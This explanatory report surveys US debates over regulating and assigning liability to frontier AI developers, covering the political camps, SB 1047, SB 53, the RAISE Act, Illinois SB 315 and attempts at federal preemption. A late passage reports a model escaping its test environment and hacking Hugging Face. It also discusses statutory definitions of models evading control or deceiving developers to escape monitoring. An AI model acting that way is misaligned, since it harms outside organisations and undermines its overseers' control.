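# Liability and regulation for frontier AI developers: the accelerationist, populist and safety positions compared

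## The three camps and the legal tools they argue about

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two kinds of law could hold these companies responsible for harm their models do. Regulation sets rules they must follow before any harm occurs, while liability lets a court order them to pay afterwards. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute of either kind for frontier AI, so the debate continues in state legislatures, courtrooms, the White House and election campaigns.

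Three camps lead that argument. Accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible, with few AI-specific rules. Populists, on the left and the right, object mainly to the power AI gives large companies over workers, families and towns. Safety advocates fear that advanced AI could cause mass death or escape human control. Nearly everyone in all three camps says companies should answer for the damage they do, but they disagree about who should hold companies to that and when.

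### Accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote the accelerationist camp's best-known texts. In a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears of human extinction were overblown. He published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" the same year. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares the manifesto with texts from two rival schools and finds that Andreessen treats growth as the source of everything good and regulators as an obstacle to the people who build.

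The "tech right" adds to this optimism the argument that the United States is in a race with China and that rules would slow only the United States. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* names David Sacks as a leading figure of this group. Sacks, an investor, was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until the spring of 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has lately become one of the industry's most vocal opponents of a slowdown.

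The camp's money goes mostly through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Fortune (2025) reported its launch as a $100 million network that would back friendly candidates from both parties. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by the director of the Higher Ground Institute, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz have since given $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given another $25 million between them. These donors stand to gain from light rules, but they prefer to speak for start-ups, which a16z calls "Little Tech". They are right that paperwork costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. That argument is much weaker against a rule that binds only the few firms, including OpenAI, that can train the largest models.

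### Populists

On the right, the loudest populist is Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House strategist who hosts the podcast *War Room*. According to Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI*, Bannon says big technology companies are building a "techno-feudalism" in which ordinary Americans become "digital serfs", and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, attacks the tech elite's "transhumanism". The former Fox News host Tucker Carlson shares their worries about lost jobs, children's safety and the erosion of religious values.

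Bernie Sanders, the independent Vermont senator, is the leading figure on the left. In the September edition of her guide, *AI Factions*, Gage writes that left populists start from the question of who has power, while the other factions start from what AI is. Two teachers' unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, help fund Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants to make AI industry money toxic to any candidate who takes it. A veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead a second group, Tomorrow Together. Organized labor is divided. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centers bring, and they resist talk of a moratorium.

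Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington, on September 15, 2026. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed on the problem but on little else. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems more intelligent than humans, and a treaty with China to pause advanced development. Bannon, who told the audience "We're not doomers," wanted to cut China off from American chips and expel Chinese nationals from AI laboratories.

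### Safety advocates

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, left Google and has since repeatedly warned that a machine more intelligent than its makers might escape their control. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence manifesto for the safety camp that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both continued to build AI.

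The safety camp is still divided over how far governments should restrict the most advanced AI work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to halt that work or strictly control it. Others would let the companies continue under binding tests and outside checks. According to Gage, the dispute centers on Anthropic, which some safety advocates see as hypocritical and others see as the best hope.

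Anthropic also pays for much of the camp's politics, and Public First Action, the main electoral group for regulating frontier developers, depends heavily on its money. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the group as a counterweight to Leading the Future, and Anthropic has given it $40 million, as The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports. In September Gage could find no other disclosed donor to the group. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC that favors regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

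### Companies and people who fit no single camp

OpenAI is even harder to place. Its president funds Leading the Future, yet in September 2026 Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry should "pace the frontier", meaning slow the most advanced work. At that time, the largest single donor to the populists' Guardrails Alliance was an OpenAI employee, who had given $200,000. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls him probably the accelerationists' most eloquent spokesman.

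The rival super PACs are also closer in policy than their advertising suggests. CNBC found that both networks accept some guardrails, overlap on protecting children, and differ most on whether a federal standard should displace state laws. Josh Vlasto, speaking for Leading the Future, told CNBC that it supported New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. But the group's Democratic arm spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote the law, when he ran for Congress.

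Critics of money in politics group the two sides together. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats OpenAI, Anthropic and a few wealthy individuals as one small group of donors that gave more than $180 million before the midterms. Colin McGlynn of the advocacy group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic that he would rather none of these committees existed, but prefers that some of the money support regulation.

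Many participants belong to no camp. AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, care most about harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the "AI as normal technology" school, compare AI to electricity and reject "both utopian and dystopian visions" of it (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). According to The American Conservative, most elected Republicans are pro-business and usually vote with the accelerationists, but give the skeptics minor concessions.

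Published lists of the factions therefore differ. Gage and Texas Public Radio each count six, but Gage includes left and right populists and a group of "pragmatists", while the radio guide counts effective altruists, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk, separately from safety advocates. A single organization can also fit two camps. Gage lists Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of the tech right, whereas The American Conservative quotes one of its advisers comparing unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. The three labels work best as names for priorities, and a person can hold more than one.

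Positions also change. In May 2026, after tests showed that new models could help unskilled attackers carry out extensive cyberattacks, an administration with a firmly accelerationist record began considering government review of models before release. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, took this as proof that "accelerationist versus doomer" had always been a false choice.

### Rules that apply before harm

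Disclosure is the lightest tool. A cereal company must print the sugar content on the box, but it may sell as sugary a cereal as it likes. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* uses this comparison to propose an "AI model facts" label listing who built the model, when they released it, what it is for, which languages it supports and on what terms people may use it. New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches. Of the two, only the RAISE Act's disclosures could give a regulator information about danger.

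An independent auditor would check whether an AI developer follows its own safety plan or a legal standard. Public companies must already pay an outside accountant to examine their books, because investors would be unwise to take management's word for them. An audit's value depends on the auditor's independence. In September 2026, Sacks attacked the independence of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, writing that it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post, which gives no particulars. Still, any audit law would have to settle who pays the auditor and who may dismiss one.

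Pre-release approval is the most restrictive of the three tools and the only one that lets the government keep a product off the market before anything has gone wrong. It also holds back useful products along with dangerous ones during the review. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trials and approved it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said in May 2026 that AI models might need a similar process. Frazier, who supports some vetting, argues that the president has no authority to impose pre-release approval and that Congress would have to pass a law.

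### Liability that applies after harm

Negligence is the ordinary rule for accidents. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable because a reasonable driver would have watched the road. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the injury. The second step is difficult with frontier AI because a court has to decide what a careful developer would do, and the industry has few settled practices to use as a guide. The firm a16z wants judges to give weight to good-faith safeguards that suit a company's size.

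Under strict liability, a firm is liable for harm it causes even if it took every precaution. If a demolition firm's explosives crack a neighbor's wall, the firm must pay for the damage, but the neighbor still has to prove that the blast caused it. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* warns against proposals of this kind, which it calls "absolute liability".

Product liability concerns goods that are defective in one of three ways. A toaster has a manufacturing defect if it leaves the factory with a loose wire, and a design defect if the whole model line overheats because of its design. It can also be defective because it lacks a warning that the buyer needed. American courts generally apply strict liability to manufacturing defects and something closer to negligence to the other two.

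To decide whether a product's design is defective, many courts weigh its risk against its utility. Suppose a company saves $2 million by selling a million heaters without a $2 cut-off switch. If the switch would have prevented ten fires, each costing customers $500,000, their losses total $5 million, and a jury may well call the design defective. The calculation is harder for a chatbot, because the equivalent of the switch may be a filter that also blocks thousands of legitimate requests, and a16z argues that a developer under pressure to bring risk close to zero would end up selling a much less useful tool. Courts must also first decide whether software counts as a product. In the European Union, strict product rules cover standalone software from December 9, 2026, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

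Accelerationists who praise liability often want to limit it. The a16z guide proposes a presumption that the user, not the developer, is liable for what a model produces on request. It also suggests caps on some damages, a deadline for suing over old releases, and an end to "joint and several" liability in AI cases. Ending joint and several liability would matter a great deal. Suppose a court finds a hacker 90 percent at fault for a $10 million loss and the developer of the AI tool 10 percent. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from the developer. Under a16z's rule, the developer owes $1 million, and the victim has to find the hacker to collect the rest.

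A liability shield, or safe harbor, combines the two kinds of legal tools. It protects a company from lawsuits if the company meets stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan or passing an audit. Whether this is a fair trade depends on how demanding the conditions are.

### Who may sue, and under whose law

A private right of action is a clause in a statute that lets an injured person sue under it. If a restaurant serves spoiled fish, for example, legislators can allow both a health department fine and a lawsuit by the customer who fell ill, or only the fine. Without a private right of action, enforcement rests with officials such as a state attorney general, who have limited staff and their own priorities. The a16z guide would leave claims about AI development to those officials, to spare start-ups from weak lawsuits.

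Hawley took the opposite side at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He said agencies usually end up captured by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman replied that people already could under other laws, and agreed that clearer laws would be good. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry who was also a witness, objected that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the exchange.

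Preemption determines whether federal or state rules apply. A refrigerator in Ohio meets the same federal efficiency standard as one in California because Congress has barred states from setting their own for most household appliances. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, so a broadly worded federal AI statute could block lawsuits as well as state safety rules. On this point, a16z's papers differ. The roadmap would leave states free to hear injury claims, while the liability guide calls for Congress to take the lead on liability for AI development. Public First wants a federal law that preserves states' powers, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a Russian report on its post-election memo.

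### Why a camp picks one tool over another

Sacks stated the accelerationist preference most clearly in his September 13 post, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it wise and to stop asking for "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". His camp prefers liability because companies can launch without permission and pay nothing if they harm no one. Safety advocates want checks before launch because courts cannot compensate people killed in a catastrophe or collect more than a company owns. Among the populists, Hawley favors lawsuits because he distrusts agencies, while Sanders, who thinks profit drives the companies' decisions, would rather ban the most dangerous work.

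As Sacks's word "supersedes" suggests, the tools can conflict. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that when the FDA has approved a medical device through its full pre-market review, federal law bars most state-law suits over the device's safety. A year later the Court allowed a patient's suit over a prescription drug's warnings; Congress had written a preemption clause for devices but not for such drugs. An approval regime for AI could therefore bar the lawsuits that populists want or leave them available, depending on a sentence or two in the statute.

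Marcus replies to Sacks that aviation has, and needs, both regulation and liability. Regulators certify an aircraft's design before it flies, and victims' families can still sue after a crash. Marcus suspects that investors like Sacks praise lawsuits partly to protect their holdings from regulation. According to Marcus, Hawley now wants both regulation and liability.

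## State safety laws: California's vetoed SB 1047 and the narrower laws that followed

At the end of August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that combined regulation and liability for frontier AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws that keep the bill's central requirement, that a company write a safety plan and follow it, but have much smaller penalties and no general duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

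### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", defined until 2027 as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) would have had the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

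The duties all concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

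SB 1047 would have required a developer to protect a model against theft and adopt a written safety and security protocol before training it. The protocol had to include tests for unreasonable risk of critical harm and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy, show the attorney general the full one on request, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

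The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and switching off every copy of the model under its control. It required companies that rented out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked a court to order the company to stop it. The largest fines would have applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation, or $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. The state could also have claimed damages, including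 punitive damages. An earlier version let the state seek penalties before any harm occurred, but legislators removed that power in August 2024 at Anthropic's suggestion.

In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol against those of companies with similarly powerful models. Negligence law still lacks such a benchmark for frontier AI. Members of the public could not have sued under SB 1047, but employees who suffered retaliation for whistleblowing could have sought a court order. The bill would not have changed existing rights to sue for injury.

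### The arguments and the veto

Wiener defended the bill as narrow, stressing that its spending thresholds would exempt most small start-ups, and argued that California had a responsibility to lead because Congress had been slow to regulate technology (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). Hinton backed him. Anthropic offered guarded support, judging that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but calling some parts "concerning or ambiguous". OpenAI and a16z opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, who wrote that it would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

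Supporters of open-weight models objected specifically to SB 1047's requirement that developers take reasonable care over modified copies of their models as well as the originals. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see nor prevent this. Critics feared that no cautious company would publish a powerful model under this requirement, and that researchers and small firms who depend on free models would lose them.

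The final text addressed part of this objection. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to recall models from strangers' computers. A company that spent heavily on fine-tuning a model would have been responsible for the result. But stripping out safeguards can cost very little, and the original developer would still have had to test and plan for such tampering. Safety advocates saw this as the purpose of the rule, because if a model becomes a weapon once someone removes its safeguards, publishing it is the dangerous act. Whether they are right depends on how much a downloaded model adds to what a determined attacker could already do, and in 2024 neither side had much evidence on that.

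Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", without considering whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing. He did not mention open models or liability.

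The point about small models has some merit, but it supports widening the bill as much as rejecting it. The point about basic functions is weaker, because the duties fell on the company that trained the model. A business using the model to summarize emails would have had no new duties. In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener protested that the veto message faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and he added that voluntary commitments from industry are unenforceable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Alongside the veto, Newsom asked several academics, including Li, to lead a study of the risks.

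### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) again defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how customers use it, which is the kind of size test Newsom had criticized. The important change from SB 1047 was in the duties the law imposes.

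Every company that trains a frontier model must publish a short report with each new release and notify the state of "critical safety incidents". Large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. About every three months, large frontier developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

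The company largely decides what commitments to make in its framework. For example, it must explain its approach to outside testing, but the law does not require it to commission any. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but a company that makes few commitments is unlikely to be fined for that.

New York also narrowed its RAISE Act. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on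 March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, they also dropped the original test of $100 million in training costs.

New York's law still differs from California's in some details. The Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, can write further rules and enforce them. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an article written by a language model. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

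Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require an independent audit every year. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. They assess whether the company has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, and the company publishes a redacted report. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires only one audit, when a company first becomes large enough.

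| Measure | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Outside checks | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | 72 hours | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost, after harm or imminent threat; damages as well | Yearly audit | Attorney general; employees over retaliation |
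| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | None required | Attorney general; employees over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million per violation | One audit, on first qualifying | State officials |
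| Illinois SB 315 (main duties from January 2028) | As in SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly audit | Attorney general |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal (pending) | As in SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly audit, and an evaluation at least every 120 days | Attorney general; employees over retaliation |

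The Illinois audits drew most of the opposition. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, said companies would have to open sensitive systems to "untested auditors", according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. His concern is reasonable, because auditing frontier AI is new and lacks the settled standards that accountants use. Still, an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own written plan needs less judgment than one who must decide whether a model is safe.

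Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety laws, told legislators that three leading developers had found that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. These companies have little reason to exaggerate a danger that invites regulation, although a warning can also make their products seem powerful. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, pointed to an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a water utility in which AI played a part. These are serious harms, but many such events would fall well below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

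OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which the Illinois House passed unanimously and the Senate passed 52 to 5. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company wanted similar laws in other states, which would spare it from having to follow conflicting ones. Didech, who would have preferred Congress to act, said, "The states shouldn't be doing this." Illinois legislators were also considering SB 3444, a bill to protect developers from liability for catastrophes.

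### What legislators gave up

SB 53 leaves out much of the liability in the vetoed SB 1047. It imposes no general duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and it does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also omits the attorney general's power to seek damages and a clause that would have let courts hold affiliated companies liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying. Nor does it include SB 1047's shutdown requirement, checks on customers of computing clusters, or proposed nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

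SB 53 has a flat cap on fines, whereas SB 1047 would have tied them to the size of the training run. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have brought a $100 million fine for a $1 billion training run. The SB 53 maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. In Massachusetts, an earlier bill by state senator Barry Finegold would have required a "killswitch" for the highest-risk models, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's summary. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists that bill's fines as 5 to 15 percent of training costs. The current Massachusetts proposal includes neither the killswitch requirement nor fines tied to training costs.

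Anthropic had objected to penalties before harm occurred, OpenAI and a16z had opposed SB 1047 as a whole, and Hochul had objected that the duties in New York's bill were vague. Safety groups accepted the narrower laws. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists among its sponsors the Secure AI Project, the AI safety group Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality.

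None of the enacted laws shields developers from liability. SB 53 expressly preserves other legal rights and remedies, so an injured person can still bring a negligence claim and might use a company's broken promise as evidence. But a private plaintiff cannot sue for breach of the statute's safety duties.

### Massachusetts and the split between the companies

The Massachusetts proposal would add outside judgments about the models themselves. Finegold's AI provisions are part of a long economic development bill. A floor amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), proposed the strictest parts on July 23, 2026, and the Senate passed the bill with that language the next day.

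Under the Massachusetts Legislature's text, a large frontier developer must publish a risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the remaining danger. It must also hire at least one outside evaluator within 30 days of each report and have an evaluation at least once every 120 days. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* gives the evaluation interval as four months, which is roughly the same. Because both deadlines apply, a company reporting every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year, while one reporting every 120 days could manage with three.

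Evaluators would have access to the company's most capable models and unredacted documents, and could question its staff. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk and whether the models could automate AI research. Their published report must state whether they disagree with any of the company's claims. Evaluators must be financially independent of the company, but the company may pay them at market rates if the state finds no other funding. To limit this conflict of interest, the proposal bans payment that depends on the evaluation's result and directs the attorney general to develop qualification standards and explore licensing and pooled funding. The thresholds are almost identical to SB 53's, except that catastrophic risk begins at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage instead of just above those figures.

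Anthropic supports the Massachusetts bill, and Google and OpenAI oppose it. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to legislators on August 18 and 19, urging them to copy Illinois. XTB's *OpenAI a Anthropic sa sporia o najprísnejšie pravidlá pre AI v USA* (in Slovak) reports that OpenAI argued frequent checks and differing state rules could delay new models, including ones meant for cyber defense, and that Anthropic replied that developers should not be the only judges of their own systems.

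The Senate's text does not require a release to wait for an evaluation, and the state could not block a model because of a bad report. OpenAI's warning about delay therefore looks overstated, although repeated reviews would take up the time of the staff who prepare releases. Anthropic has commercial reasons for its position, since a company that already invites outside testers loses less when the law forces its rivals to do the same. Both companies also have business with the state. OpenAI supplies the technology behind an assistant for Massachusetts officials, and state officials have discussed a larger local presence with Anthropic.

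The proposal may still fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The House passed its version of the development bill by 148 votes to 2 without any frontier AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30. The session ends on January 5, 2027, and unfinished bills expire with it (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If the chambers agree, Governor Maura Healey would still have to sign the bill.

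### What the laws cost and what they have produced

Opponents and supporters have argued about compliance costs with almost no figures. In Illinois, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, but he did not estimate the cost. The audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, not to the kind of firm he described.

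Indirect evidence suggests that disclosure costs the largest companies little. California's legislators found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, said the Illinois requirements mirror what leading developers already do. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. If the companies were already doing what the laws require, the laws changed their behavior less than the governors who signed them implied. Recurring evaluations in Massachusetts would cost more, but nobody has published a reliable estimate.

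Most of the record so far consists of documents the companies wrote about themselves. New York's and Illinois's main duties have not yet taken effect. In California, the public cannot request incident reports, and the Office of Emergency Services need not publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known as of early December 2026. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents to the state but could not be fined under SB 53 for failing to do so.

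OpenAI has pointed out a gap in California's definition of an incident. After one of its models escaped a test environment in 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company called for SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes this as a surprising reversal. OpenAI wants a duty to monitor for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential data.

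The gap extends beyond the testing stage. Under SB 53, theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model breaking into another company's servers and taking its data, without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, would usually not meet the definition. The Massachusetts proposal removes the injury requirement for stolen parameters and counts any loss of control that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI opposes the proposal because of its evaluations, so the company's request to California would extend monitoring without giving outside evaluators a recurring role.

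### Where populists stood

Populists did little to shape these laws, which leave out most of what they want. None lets the public sue for breach of the safety duties, the remedy Hawley prefers, and none deals with lost jobs, children's use of chatbots or the towns where companies build data centers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA did urge Newsom to sign SB 1047, though. Both that bill and SB 53 included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended for researchers without a large company's budget. Under SB 53, labor organizations would hold three of the 14 seats on the body designing it, but that part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it.

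Politicians still used populist language to promote the measures. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he accused Congress and the president of being "captive to special interests" and said the state was holding Big Tech accountable. OpenAI had endorsed the bill, and Anthropic's representatives attended the signing. A populist suspicious of large companies could reasonably conclude that Illinois had asked the industry for something it was already willing to give. Populists fought harder over the states' right to pass such laws, once accelerationists in Washington tried to override state laws.

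## Attempts to stop states from regulating AI, 2025–2026

Since May 2025, accelerationists in Washington have tried to preempt state AI laws before Congress agrees on federal rules to replace them. They failed twice in Congress in 2025. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to sue states, issue legal statements against their AI laws and withhold broadband money from them. California, New York and Illinois have still kept their frontier safety laws.

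### The ten-year moratorium and the 99–1 vote

The first attempt was a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The version the House passed on May 22, 2025 would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted by the law firm Proskauer). The clause had a few exceptions but set no federal standard to replace the laws it suspended. The law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote that it would have stopped more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures.

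Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes. But a budget bill may contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who favored a single national rule, was unsure the moratorium could get through Senate procedure. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied it to money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for bringing fast internet to places without it. According to Charlie Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), supporters also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", exempted "generally applicable" laws and cut its length from ten years to five.

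Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated the five-year version. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), it would have let states keep enforcing general laws against harmful uses of AI, but only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on the technology. A company could have used that condition to challenge a child-safety law in court. Blackburn backed out, citing "problems with the language", and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to delete the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

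That margin overstates how widely senators opposed the idea. After the deal collapsed, Cruz himself urged his colleagues to remove the provision, Tech Policy Press reported. He said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. If Cruz was right, a few senators decided the outcome. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI politics, thinks the tech right held back because the moratorium looked likely to lose once the public noticed it.

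### Why populists and safety advocates both opposed it

Blackburn said the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it blocked state regulation. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also asked senators to remove the provision. When the Senate voted to remove it, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, called the vote a "monumental win for Republican Governors".

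Populists saw the moratorium as a favor to companies they already distrusted. Bannon's view of those companies is harsher than Blackburn's. Mint quotes him calling the heads of the leading AI firms "the four horsemen of the apocalypse".

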